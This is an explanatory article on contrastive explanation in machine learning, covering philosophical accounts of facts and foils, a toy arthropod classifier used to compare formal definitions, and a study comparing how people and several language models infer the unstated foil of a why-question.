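# Contrastive explanations in machine learning: how contrast cases are specified and what formal encodings must allow for

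## What is a contrast question?

A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is something that happened and Q is an alternative the questioner has in mind. Philosophers worked out the idea in the 1980s for explanation in general. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the behaviour of computer models understandable to people, took it up because a person puzzled by a model's output has usually expected a different one. Miller (2021) points out in *Contrastive explanation* that users of the early medical expert system MYCIN could already ask it "Why didn't you do X?"

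The usual setting is a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes. Its input is a set of features describing one case, such as an animal's number of legs or a loan applicant's income, and its output is a class label, such as "bee" or "loan refused".

The output to be explained is the fact, written P, and what the questioner compares it with is the contrast case, written Q. Q is usually something that could have happened instead but did not, in which case it is called a foil, a term from the philosopher Peter Lipton. If someone who expected "fly" asks why the classifier gave "bee" instead, "bee" is the fact and "fly" is the foil. The fact and the foil have to exclude each other. If a number is 4, it makes no sense to ask why it is at most 5 rather than at least 0, because it is both.

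### Willie Sutton and the priest

People often leave the foil unsaid, so a single sentence can express two different questions. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel illustrated this in 1981 with a story about the American bank robber Willie Sutton. In Garfinkel's version, a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "That's where the money is." *50 words for snow 7* (2017), a blog post on explanation in science, spells out the two foils. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks rather than earn an honest living, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than, for example, corner stores. Sutton's reply is true and explains his choice of target, but it doesn't answer the priest's question, because honest people also know that banks have money.

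The exchange with the priest probably never took place. O'Toole (2013), in *I rob banks because that's where the money is*, found the line credited to Sutton in *The Saturday Evening Post* in January 1951, and then in a newspaper interview of March 1952 that makes the foil explicit. Sutton had been stealing jewels, but they were getting hard to dispose of, so he went back to banks, because that's where the money was. The line therefore answers the question of why he robbed banks rather than stealing jewels. In his 1976 memoir, Sutton denied having said it, then asked himself the question again and answered "Because I enjoyed it", which is a better answer to what the priest was asking.

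Some questions have more than two readings. The set of alternatives against which someone asks a why-question is its contrast class, and each alternative in it that did not come true is a foil. *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, a chapter that builds on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, gives the example of asking why Adam ate the apple. The foil might be Adam throwing the apple away, Adam eating some other fruit, or Satan eating the apple. "Because he was hungry" explains why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away, but not why he chose it over the other fruits, since any of them would have fed him. A questioner may have one foil in mind or a class of them ("rather than any other fruit").

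Sometimes Q did happen, but in another case. A user may ask why a classifier labelled this image "bee" but a very similar image "fly", or why this month's version of a model gives a different output from last month's on the same input. The contrast case is then an actual case rather than a foil. Miller calls such questions bi-factual because both outputs are facts, as opposed to counterfactual "rather than" questions, whose foil is hypothetical. Bi-factual questions come up in practice. Miller cites a study of intensive-care clinicians, some of whom wanted to see past patients with similar complaints and vital signs but not necessarily the same diagnosis.

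Theories of causation also use the word "counterfactual", for a situation in which a suspected cause is missing, such as this bee having had two wings. A foil is an alternative to the effect, such as the output having been "fly". *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, distinguishes the two. They are easy to distinguish for a classifier, because the missing cause is a change to the input and the foil is a change to the output.

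### Four arthropods

The same survey gives a small example that is useful for comparing definitions, in which an imaginary system sorts images of arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders) by five features.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
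| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

In Miller's 2021 paper, any combination of values outside these four rows gives the output "Unknown". Miller presents the table as a lay model, so it is not a reliable source on zoology. It also models the classifier rather than nature. An animal's genes make it a bee, but having four wings is part of what makes this system output "bee".

Suppose an image shows six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings, and the output is "bee". We can find out why by changing the features one at a time. With seven legs, the combination matches no row and the output becomes "Unknown". The same happens without the stinger, with one eye fewer, with eyes that are not compound, or with two wings. Each of the five features made a difference, so a full answer to the plain question "why bee?" lists all five.

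Now the question is why the output was "bee" rather than "fly". In the table, bees and flies both have six legs, five eyes and compound eyes, so none of these features can explain why the output was one and not the other. But a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. Looking for such differences reflects the intuition behind Lipton's Difference Condition, which requires an answer to cite a causal difference between what happened and what did not. Miller observes that someone who knows only the number of wings cannot explain why the output was "bee", but can still give a satisfactory answer to "why bee rather than fly?" by saying that it has four wings instead of two.

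How much a contrast shortens an explanation depends on the foil. A bee and a beetle differ in three features (stinger, number of eyes, wings), while a fly and a beetle differ only in number of eyes. A bee and a spider differ in all five features, so the contrast doesn't shorten the explanation. The answer to "Why bee rather than Unknown?" also includes all five, because changing any one of them would have produced "Unknown". In this table, then, the plain question amounts to a contrast question with an uninteresting foil.

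A foil does not always determine the answer. Miller's 2018 survey includes an invented dialogue in which a user asks why image J was labelled "spider" instead of "beetle". The program correctly replies that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. But according to the survey's table, spiders and beetles also differ in how many eyes they have, in whether the eyes are compound, and in their wings. The program reported only one of these four differences, so something besides the contrast determined which one it reported.

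### Choosing among candidate explanations

That remaining choice is part of the explanation selection problem. This is the task of choosing, from the candidate explanations of an output, one that meets stated constraints and is best by a stated preference. It has six parts.

- A model *f*, which here is the table.
- An input *x*, here the five values found in the image, with the output *f*(*x*) = "bee".
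- A question, such as "why bee?" or "why bee rather than fly?"
- A set *E* of candidate explanations. If a candidate is any non-empty set of features that an explainer might cite, *E* has 2⁵ − 1 = 31 members.
- A set *C* of constraints that an acceptable candidate must satisfy.
- A preference order over the candidates, such as "the fewer features, the better".

A solution is a candidate in *E* that satisfies every constraint in *C* and that no other such candidate beats in the preference order. There may be several solutions, or none.

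The question supplies the contrast case, which is encoded as a constraint in *C*. For "why bee?", the constraints might require only that each cited feature made a difference to the output. All five features did, so all 31 candidates pass. "Why bee rather than fly?" adds a contrast constraint, which requires each cited feature to have a different value in a fly. Only three candidates pass: the stinger, the wings, and the two together. With the same model, input and preference order, seven candidates would pass if the contrast case were "beetle", and all 31 would pass if it were "spider".

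The preference order then determines which of the remaining candidates is the solution. If it ranks complete answers highest, the solution for bee and fly is the stinger together with the wings, which is Miller's answer. If it ranks short answers highest, the stinger alone ties with the wings alone, and the explainer needs a further rule. In the dialogue about the spider and the beetle, 15 candidates satisfy the contrast constraint, and four of them, including the legs, tie for shortest.

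A background constraint is a condition on which inputs or changes are possible or acceptable, whatever the contrast case. For example, advice to become younger is no use to someone whose loan application failed, whichever outcome she had hoped for.

A designer could also leave the contrast out of *C* and weigh it against brevity in the preference order. A shorter explanation may then rank higher even if it doesn't address the contrast. "Because it has six legs" is shorter than "because it has a stinger and four wings", but it doesn't help somebody who expected a fly, since flies also have six legs.

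*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool close to this general form for explaining decision trees, which are models that reach an output through a chain of tests on the features. The tool represents the tree, the input and the user's background knowledge as linear constraints, which are equations and inequalities such as "wings ≤ 2". The user can add conditions on the alternative and choose a quantity to optimise, and the tool computes the answers that meet all of these requirements.

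The arthropod table simplifies the problem in one respect: exactly one combination of values counts as a fly, so "what a fly would have had" has a single meaning. A real image classifier gives the label "fly" to many different images. Some differ from the picture of the bee mainly in the wings, others in colour, angle or background. Someone has to choose one of these possible flies as the foil before listing how it differs from the bee.

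### Three meanings of "contrastive explanation"

The field's vocabulary is unsettled. Miller lists papers that variously use the terms "pertinent negatives", "fault lines" and "foils", and "contrastive explanation" itself has at least three meanings.

Miller uses "contrastive explanation" to mean an answer to the question "why P rather than Q?". Such an answer cites a difference between P and Q. For example, an answer to "why is this insect a bee rather than a fly?" could cite its stinger, which a fly lacks, and its four wings, since a fly has two.

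State and colleagues use the same phrase for an input that resembles the actual one but receives a different output. Many other researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, a name State and colleagues avoid because "counterfactual" has another meaning in work on causality. It answers the question of what the input should look like for the output to change. The answer is a full set of values, such as six legs, no stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and two wings, for which the output is "fly".

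Researchers in formal explainability, who use logic to guarantee that explanations are rigorous, have a third meaning. They look for a minimal set of features whose values could change so that the output changes, while all other features stay the same. "Minimal" means that every feature in the set is needed. This minimal contrastive set lists the features but not their new values. For a change from "bee" to "fly", it is {stinger, wings}.

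When the foil is "fly", all three meanings lead to the stinger and the wings, which may be one reason people confuse them. They lead to different answers when nobody specifies the foil. The nearest inputs with a different output are then only one feature away, such as a bee with five legs, and their output is "Unknown". The minimal contrastive sets shrink to single features, one for each column of the table, and a person who expected a fly learns nothing from either these sets or the nearest inputs.

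The meanings can differ even when the foil is fixed, because a good answer to a contrast question may not describe a change that would produce the other output. "It has eight legs, and beetles have six" is a reasonable answer to why the output was "spider" rather than "beetle". But if only the number of legs were changed to six, the system would output "Unknown", because the eyes and wings would still be wrong for a beetle. Getting "beetle" requires changing the legs, the number of eyes, the type of eyes and the wings, and the only minimal contrastive set for that change contains all four.

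Miller objects that most research on "why not?" questions produces counterfactual explanations without explicitly using the difference between fact and foil. He grants that the distinction may be trivial algorithmically, since a program that has both inputs can easily compare them. But he considers it a crucial step in helping people understand a model's decisions, and he thinks it needs more research on human users.

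## What must a contrastive answer contain, according to philosophy and social science?

The demand that an answer use the difference between fact and foil grew out of an older problem in philosophy. An event has many causes, but only a few of them explain it to anyone. Lewis's *Causal Explanation* (1986) gives the example of a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car together. Each of these had causes of its own, so the crash's causal history also includes the building of the road and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother.

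Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. A speaker can name one cause, trace a chain of causes, or rule something out. If a CIA man was standing nearby when a statesman dropped dead, "just coincidence" explains his presence by telling us that the recent history contains no plot. A complete explanation would give the whole causal history, which nobody is ever likely to know or convey, so people select part of it. Two people can agree about everything that caused a crash, but one blames the tyre and the other blames the driver's upbringing because different parts of the history matter for their purposes. A questioner indicates which part matters to her by naming a contrast case.

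### Spaces of alternatives

Alan Garfinkel, the source of the Sutton story, held in 1981 that a why-question has a space of alternatives, and that an explanation accounts for why one of them occurred instead of the others. This suggests that a more detailed explanation is not always better. Suppose a drunk man crashes his car on the way home from a party, and his wife asks why he crashed when equally drunk guests got home safely. A full physical description of the car and the road may explain why the crash began at one moment rather than the moment before, but it doesn't answer her question. In *Theory and Contrastive Explanation in Ethnography*, Lichterman and Reed (2014) turn Garfinkel's idea into a method for sociologists, who should use theory to construct the "contrast space" of their topic so that they have a clear causal question.

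In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) identifies a why-question with a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩. P is the topic, the fact to be explained. X is the contrast class, which includes P. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason.

The relevance relation is the part that later work most often leaves out. It specifies what kind of answer the questioner wants, which the contrast class cannot do. "Why does the blood circulate through the body?" has two good answers, that the heart pumps it and that it brings oxygen to the tissues, and the questioner may want only one of them. Similarly, a father who asks his son why the porch light is on normally wants to hear that they are expecting company. But if the two of them are rewiring the house and he fears a short circuit, he wants to hear about the switch, even though the foil is still the light being off.

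A direct answer in this theory has the form "P in contrast to the rest of X because A". It is true if P is true, every other member of X is false, and A is true, where A must bear the relation R to P and X. The word "because" signals only that A is relevant in this sense, so A need not be a cause. Van Fraassen remarks that if someone asks for the events leading up to a conductor's warping, even spells cast by witches would count as relevant, and he leaves rejecting such answers to a later stage.

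At that later stage, the listener asks how likely A is to be true, how far it favours P over the alternatives, and whether some other answer makes it redundant. The second question is the hardest. Bengt Hansson had proposed that A is a good answer if, given A, P is more probable than the average member of the contrast class. But nearly everybody recovers from a cold, so by this rule "because she took vitamin C" is a good answer to why someone recovered even if vitamin C has no effect. Van Fraassen looks instead at how A changes the probabilities. In his example, ten out of a thousand alternatives, P among them, each have a probability of 0.099, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.01. After we learn A, P has a probability of 0.09 and each of the other 999 has about 0.0009. A favours P because P, though slightly less probable than before, was tied with nine alternatives and is now about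 a hundred times as probable as any other. Van Fraassen says he is less confident in this part of the theory than in the rest, and he gives no formula for weighing the three considerations against each other.

He also denies that complete information would be an explanation. He argues that an all-knowing being without particular interests would never have a why-question, and so would have no explanations in our sense. For Lewis, by contrast, the whole explanation exists whether or not anyone asks for it.

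### Lewis and Lipton on the difference that explains

Most of the other accounts require the answer to cite a cause, and try to specify which one. *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation* (Ylikoski, 2001) summarises Germund Hesslow's 1983 proposal, which Hesslow illustrates with a barn that burns down. The explanatory factor must be a cause of this fire and must be missing from the cases with which we compare the barn. If we compare it with barns of similar material and use that have never burned, its dry timber, which they share, explains nothing, but faulty wiring might. If we compare the barn with itself a week earlier, wiring that has been faulty for years doesn't explain the fire either, and we need something that changed.

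Hesslow lists five sources of comparison. The two used above are what is normal for similar things and what was normal for the same thing earlier. The other three are a theoretical ideal (such as the perfect market in economics), what the person expected, and how someone ought to have behaved. Ylikoski adds that scientists reverse the comparison when they ask about the normal case, for example why grass is green rather than red.

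Lewis proposes a different test, which Lipton presents in *Making a Difference* (1993): to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Lewis's example is his own visit to Monash University, in Melbourne, in 1979. His invitation from Monash explains why he went there rather than to Oxford, because it would not have caused him to go to Oxford. His wish to go where he had good friends was also a cause of the visit, but it doesn't explain the choice, because he had good friends in Oxford too and the wish would equally have been a cause of his going there.

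Lipton objects that Oxford might have invited Lewis too. The invitation from Monash would then not explain why he chose Monash, yet it would still pass the test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. One could try to repair the test by requiring that no event of the same type would have caused Q. This excludes the Monash invitation when both universities sent one, but it also excludes it when only Monash did, which is the case where it was a good explanation. Even in that case, if Lewis travels only where he is invited, an invitation would have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford.

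Under Lipton's own rule, the Difference Condition, we explain why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. We start from a cause of P, such as the invitation from Monash, and identify the event that would bear the same relation to Q, here an invitation from Oxford. We then check that this event did not occur. If both universities invited him, the condition correctly rules out the Monash invitation as an explanation. Lewis asks what would have caused Q in a situation that never arose, while Lipton looks for a difference in what actually happened. He models the rule on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, the logic of the controlled experiment, in which we compare a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't and look for a cause present only in the first.

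In the arthropod table, Lewis's and Lipton's tests both select the stinger and the wings to explain why the output was "bee" rather than "fly". But suppose image J shows a bee, image K shows a fly, and someone asks why J rather than K received the label "bee". Lewis's test allows the legs in J as part of the answer, because they are a cause of J's label and could never have been a cause of K's label, since they are in a different image. Lipton's test excludes them because the animal in K also has six legs.

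Lipton acknowledges that his rule needs an account of which event "corresponds". For example, Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that absence has no bearing on why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. Matching features in a table is trivial (wings go with wings), but the pixels of two photographs don't come already paired. The rule also works best with two actual cases. Rising temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer for which the temperature didn't rise.

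Real cases usually differ in several ways at once, as the spider and the beetle do in the arthropod example. According to Ylikoski, Lipton proposed to narrow down the differences by preferring causes that the listener doesn't already know about, and causes that are sufficient or necessary in the circumstances. Ylikoski finds this incomplete because he also wants the explainer to be able to say, at least in outline, *how* the cited factor led to P rather than Q. He thinks philosophers overlook this requirement because they choose familiar examples in which everybody already knows how the cause works.

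### Is it only "P and not Q"?

In 1988, Dennis Temple argued that contrast questions need no special theory. He proposed that asking why P rather than Q is the same as asking why P and not Q, and that we can explain this conjunction as we explain anything else. The notes *Some Reduction Theorems on "Why?" Questions* grant that the two forms seem to mean the same.

Lipton replies with the example of paresis, a late form of syphilis. In the philosophers' version of the facts, only people with untreated syphilis develop it, few of them do, and nobody knows why those few. Suppose Smith had untreated syphilis and developed paresis, while Jones had neither. We can explain why Smith *rather than* Jones got paresis by pointing out that only Smith had syphilis. To explain why Smith got paresis *and* Jones did not, we would have to explain both facts, and we can't explain the first, because most people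 with Smith's history never develop the disease. Since we can answer the contrastive question but not the conjunctive one, they must be different questions.

Ylikoski separates two versions of Temple's claim. In the first, explaining "P and not Q" means explaining P and explaining not-Q, and Lipton's example refutes it. David-Hillel Ruben also argued against this version. Someone who explains why snow is white and why grass is not red hasn't explained why snow is white rather than grass being red, which hardly makes sense as a question. Temple could instead deny that explaining a conjunction requires explaining each half. But then his "and" must include a requirement of relevance that the logical "and" lacks, and "P and not Q" becomes just another way of writing "P rather than Q".

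A more basic difficulty is that "P and not Q" is equivalent to P when P and Q exclude each other. An output labelled "bee" is not labelled "fly" or "beetle", so "bee and not fly" and "bee and not beetle" are true of exactly the same outputs as "bee". If explaining the conjunction were enough to answer a contrastive question, "Why bee?", "Why bee rather than fly?" and "Why bee rather than beetle?" would all have the same answer, but in the arthropod table they do not. Lipton makes a similar point about a race. Its high altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie, if Johnson runs well in thin air and Christie does not, but it can't explain why he beat Williams, another high-altitude specialist. In a formal encoding, the constraint "the output is 'bee' and is not 'fly'" therefore excludes nothing that "the output is 'bee'" allows, so the encoding must represent the foil in some other way.

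Lipton is right here only if "only Smith had syphilis" is a satisfactory answer. Someone who expects an explanation to show that the outcome had to happen will reject it, because it doesn't explain why Smith was among the few people with syphilis who develop paresis. The natural response is that this is a different question, with a different foil. Van Fraassen imagines a mother asking why her eldest son, of all her sons, has paresis, and the answer is his syphilis. If someone who has just learned that every member of the son's country club has untreated syphilis asks why he, of all the members, has paresis, there is no answer. This response seems right, but it fits poorly with Ylikoski's demand for an account of how the cause works, because in this example nobody knows how syphilis leads to paresis.

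### Comparing two cases

The case of Smith and Jones also casts doubt on the rule that fact and foil exclude each other, because both men could have developed paresis. Lipton concludes that a fact P and a foil Q can be compatible, meaning that both could have happened although only P did. Someone who asks why Jane rather than Frank won the philosophy prize will still want an answer after learning that the committee sometimes awards two.

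But he also thinks that Jones is only a stand-in. We would like to compare Smith with himself in a world where he stayed healthy, but nobody can observe that world, so we pick a similar man in this one. Ylikoski builds on this point, arguing that if the comparison is really between Smith with paresis and Smith without it, "like Jones", then the alternatives do exclude each other. He claims that the same holds for every compatible contrast that has an explanatory answer. The two philosophers nearly agree here, since both use Jones for the comparison and both take the underlying question to be about Smith.

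For an encoding, it matters more whether a question involves one case or two. In 2002, Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber sorted questions on this basis into plain-fact questions and three kinds of contrastive question.

| Type | Form | Example with a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why does *a* have property P? | Why did image J get "bee"? |
| Property contrast | Why does *a* have P rather than P′? | Why did image J get "bee" rather than "fly"? |
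| Object contrast | Why does *a* have P while *b* has P′? | Why did image J get "bee" while image K got "fly"? |
| Time contrast | Why does *a* have P at one time but P′ at another? | Why does image J get "bee" now when it got "fly" last month? |

Only the property contrast has a foil. Object and time contrasts are bi-factual, and they call for different kinds of answer. If last month's image and this month's are identical, no feature of the image can explain the change of label, so the answer must cite a change in the model or in how someone ran it.

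Not every pair of events makes a sensible contrast. "Why is Kodály a Hungarian rather than a vegetarian?" fails because he could be both and the two are unrelated. Garfinkel required the alternatives to share a presupposition, but Temple pointed out that any two propositions do, since each implies that at least one of them is true. Elliott Sober required the alternatives to have a common cause. Eric Barnes objected that a single history can lead both to a candidate's election victory and to her possible depression afterwards, and these still don't contrast. He suggested that the outcomes must end the same kind of natural process. Ylikoski, who reviews these attempts, agrees with Barnes but doubts that "the same kind of process" is any clearer than Lipton's requirement that the two histories be largely similar. A classifier avoids most of this difficulty because all its labels are possible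 results of one computation.

### Why people bother with a foil

If the real question about Smith is why he fell ill rather than staying healthy, it is odd to bring in Jones. Lipton's explanation starts from the kind of conditional the question involves. We usually reason forwards from a changed cause to a changed effect, as in "if Johnson had not trained, he would not have won." A why-question makes us reason backwards and ask what would have been different beforehand if Johnson had *not* won. There are too many possibilities to say, since he might have trained less, or any of the other runners might have trained more.

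A specific contrast reduces the vagueness in two ways. It narrows the supposition from "Johnson lost" to "Johnson lost to Christie". It also holds part of the past fixed. If we ask why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, we hold fixed what the years have in common, such as the government's failure to store enough food, and the drought explains the famine. If we ask why India had a famine when other countries with a drought did not, we hold the drought fixed, and the government's failure to store enough food explains the famine. A questioner who contrasts Smith with Jones holds fixed everything their pasts have in common, whether or not she knows what that is.

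Lewis would object to this reasoning because, on Lipton's account, he holds that if the present had been different, the past would normally have been the same. Lipton replies that in a deterministic world this makes the laws of nature depend on trivial events, such as whether you read a particular article. He adds that Lewis's own test requires a different past, since if Lewis had gone to Oxford because of his friends there, he would have written different letters and booked different tickets beforehand.

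The foil also lowers the standard that an answer has to meet. On Carl Hempel's older "deductive-nomological" view, to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and prior conditions. Outside idealised systems, hardly anyone can produce such a deduction, and Lipton invites the reader to try it for Lewis's trip to Monash. Even a complete deduction might not help you repair a car that is belching black smoke. Many of the causes it lists are also causes of the car's running at all, and removing one of those might leave you with a car that neither smokes nor moves. To repair the car, you need to know why it is smoking *rather than running normally*.

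### Questions without a foil

Temple also objected that many people who ask "why P?" are puzzled about P and have no alternative in mind. Van Bouwel and Weber likewise deny that plain-fact questions have a hidden foil. They hold that such a question asks for the uninterrupted chain of causes that led to P.

Defenders of contrast have several replies. *Some Reduction Theorems on "Why?" Questions* argues that all why-questions are contrastive, because when the questioner mentions no alternative to P, the default alternative is not-P. Another reply is that a puzzled person can usually choose a foil when offered a few. The philosopher Khalifa, who calls himself a "card-carrying explanatory contrastivist", points out how different the options can be, since explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is a different job from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than biology.

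Ylikoski instead claims only that we can analyse whatever an explanation explains as a contrast, not that people always have a contrast in mind. We can ask which "rather than" questions an explanation answers, whatever the person who asked was thinking. He has found no case in which this analysis gets in the way.

Taking not-P as the foil saves the universal claim but makes it weak. Lipton found a question with the foil "rather than not-P" too vague to answer, and in the arthropod table the answer again includes all five features. Ylikoski's version is more useful, but as a method of analysis it can't establish that a person who wants the whole causal chain has asked for something else. A designer doesn't need to settle the matter, only to allow questions with no contrast constraint and to respect the foil when there is one.

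### How people choose among causes

Psychologists have also studied how ordinary speakers select which causes to mention. Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explaining is a form of conversation, in which someone explains something to someone else. Like anything else said in a conversation, the cause a speaker mentions has to be true, informative and relevant to what the listener wants to know. A cause that the listener already takes for granted doesn't meet these requirements, however important it was.

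Hilton and Ben Slugoski had proposed in 1986 that people explain events by picking out abnormal conditions. Miller's survey illustrates this with the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. "Because of faulty seals" is a better explanation than "because there was oxygen in the atmosphere", although both conditions were necessary. As in Hesslow's barn example, the explanation depends on a comparison with other cases, here other shuttles. There is oxygen at every launch, but most shuttles did not have faulty seals.

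Later work supports the general pattern. McHugh (2024), in *Causal selection and causal decision theory*, quotes a finding that Icard, Kominsky and Knobe call abnormal inflation. When an outcome requires both of two factors, people are more inclined to call one of them a cause if they regard it as abnormal. For example, they blame a forest fire on the match rather than the oxygen. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, connect such judgements with counterfactual thinking, and note that people effortlessly single out the lightning bolt that started a fire.

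Abnormality can therefore supply a foil when the questioner leaves it out. It can also help to choose between several differences, but not always. In the arthropod table, the four features that distinguish the spider from the beetle also distinguish the spider from the bee and the fly, so a preference for unusual features doesn't favor any one of the four.

Contrast also affects what people learn. Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon reported an experiment in 2017 in which participants saw items from two categories and either described them or explained why each belonged to its category. The experimenters varied which features the categories shared. Participants' explanations depended on how the two categories differed, even though the prompt named no foil. This is evidence that the available alternatives guide people's explanations. We can't tell from this experiment whether Lewis's test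 or Lipton's describes what the explainer does, because both pick out distinguishing features in a task like this.

### What reached AI research

Miller's survey brought much of this work to the attention of AI researchers. He reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science because, he argued, developers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and experts in a model are poor judges of what helps a layperson. He drew four main findings. People ask for explanations relative to a foil. They expect one or two selected causes, not the complete list. Causes satisfy them better than probabilities do. Explanation is social, because explainers adapt it to what they think the listener believes.

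Miller says that truth and likelihood still matter, but that a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy people unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalisation itself. Telling a user only that a feature made "bee" more probable than "fly" might therefore meet van Fraassen's standard of favouring but still leave the user unsatisfied.

The foil is the easiest of these findings to encode, since a program can take it as one more label. It is harder to encode why the user expected that label. Two people might both ask why an image was classified as "bee" rather than "fly", one because they overlooked the stinger and the other because they believe that flies have four wings. The fact, the foil and the differences are the same for both, but the first person needs to hear about the stinger and the second needs to hear that flies, in this system, have two wings. A label such as "fly"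 encodes very little of what either person believes. Schweder, writing on why everyday explanations often mention a single cause, argues that the context of an explanation includes the beliefs and presuppositions of both inquirer and explainer, and that a reference class encodes them.

A user's question can also rest on a mistake. If the model's output was never "bee", or if the user has misread what the label means, a good explainer corrects her before citing any difference. Ylikoski counts the failure to do so as a factual failure of the explanation. He counts answering the wrong question as a failure of communication, since the answer may be a good explanation of something the listener didn't ask about. On this view, once the question is clear, a developer can check against the model whether an answer is adequate, but has to ask the user whether that was her question.

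## How does anyone know which contrast was meant?

Users often ask only "why?" and take the foil to be obvious. Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, describe a household robot that puts a birthday cake on the patio table because it must stay cool until the party but is too big for the fridge. The robot's owner asks, "Why did you put the cake outside?" The robot could truthfully answer that the cake needs to stay cool, but she already knows that. She expected the cake to be in the fridge, so she needs to hear that it didn't fit.

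When a user asks for an explanation without stating the foil, a system can ask her what she expected, assume a foil by a fixed rule, or try to infer the one she has in mind. If there are only two possible outputs, the foil is the other one, so someone who asks why a bank refused her loan is comparing the refusal with an approval. But if the output is a medical diagnosis, the foil could be any of the other diagnoses. *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) concludes that no single strategy for finding the foil can suit every application.

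A system that uses the wrong foil can mislead the user, as the arthropod table shows. Suppose the output is "fly" and the user expected "bee", but the system uses the most similar class as the foil. That class is "beetle", which differs from "fly" only in the number of eyes, so the system answers that the animal has five eyes. This correctly answers "why fly rather than beetle?", but bees have five eyes too. If the user thinks this answers her own question, she may wrongly conclude that bees have some other number of eyes.

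Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) warn in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* that the foil a person perceives may not be the one an explanation addresses, and recommend making the foil explicit. To someone who expected a bee, "It has five eyes, whereas a beetle has two" is no more useful than "It has five eyes", but she can see that the system answered a different question.

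### How people infer a foil

According to Miller, most authors hold that people are good at inferring unstated foils. He suggests they might look for an alternative whose history resembles the fact's. They might also start from the questioner's surprise. If people ask "why?" when something violates their expectations, the foil should be whatever they expected.

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested these ideas on everyday actions. They wrote 15 vignettes, three versions each of five short scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens the window of a hot room and somebody asks why. Each vignette came with three alternatives to the actual event, such as a different person acting or the same person doing something else.

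The 200 participants, all based in the United States, were split into four groups of about 50. Every group read all 15 vignettes, but each answered a different question:

- The foil group learned what happened, read the why-question and chose what the questioner meant.
- The prior-expectation group chose what could happen next, without learning what did happen.
- The closeness group learned what happened and chose the alternative closest to it.
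- The hindsight group learned what happened and chose what could have happened instead.

For each of the 45 alternatives, Besch and Gerstenberg compared the percentage of the foil group who chose it with the percentages in the other groups. Hindsight judgements correlated with foil choices at .82 and, on their own, accounted for 67% of the variation in them. The corresponding figures were .62 and 37% for closeness, and .58 and 33% for prior expectation.

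Hindsight differs from prior expectation because the listener learns something about the alternatives from the outcome. In one version of the window scenario, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than an open window. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to do something about the heat. Once the reader learns that Sally opened the window, they can infer that Sally is hot too, or wants to do Frank a favour. The obvious alternative is now that Sally could have turned on the air conditioning. The questioner's original expectation has not changed, but the listener now has a better idea of what it was.

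The three kinds of judgement overlap strongly, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Hindsight correlated at .86 with prior expectation and .73 with closeness, and those two correlated at .67 with each other. When Besch and Gerstenberg put all three into one regression, hindsight remained a strong predictor, closeness had no clear effect, and the coefficient for prior expectation became negative. They warn that overlapping predictors can produce such reversals, so the negative sign doesn't mean that people avoid foils they had expected beforehand. Hindsight alone accounted for 67% of the variation, and adding the other two predictors raised this only to 72%. In a second analysis, of individual choices, hindsight again did best. Closeness did better than treating the three alternatives as equally likely, and prior expectation did worse.

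Hindsight's lead may come partly from the wording, since "What do you think could have happened instead?" almost asks for a foil. The vignettes also had no real questioner, so the experiment measured how people interpret a why-question but not whether they interpret it correctly. The foil group was also told to assume that the questioner knew as much about the scenario as they did, which is seldom true of a user and a classifier. In conversation, people have other cues, such as which word is stressed. "Why did *Sally* open the window?" has a different foil from "Why did Sally open the *window*?"

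### Language models on the same task

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same vignettes and questions to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered each question 50 times, each time with a single letter.

| | Vignettes where the model's usual foil was the most common human choice | Variation in foil choices accounted for by own hindsight judgements | Cross-entropy with human choices |
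|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 of 15 | 31% | 1.65 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 15 | 37% | 1.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 of 15 | 16% | 2.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 of 15 | 3% | 2.63 |
| Human participants | – | 67% | 0.86 |

Qwen2.5-7B matched the most common human choice no more often than random guessing among three alternatives would, which is about 5 of 15 vignettes. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.2 matched it much more often.

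Cross-entropy measures how badly one set of choices predicts another, so lower is better. The human figure comes from predicting half of the participants' answers from the other half's. Dividing the answers evenly among the three alternatives would score ln 3, or about 1.10. All four models did worse than that, probably because a model often gave the same answer nearly every time, even where people disagreed.

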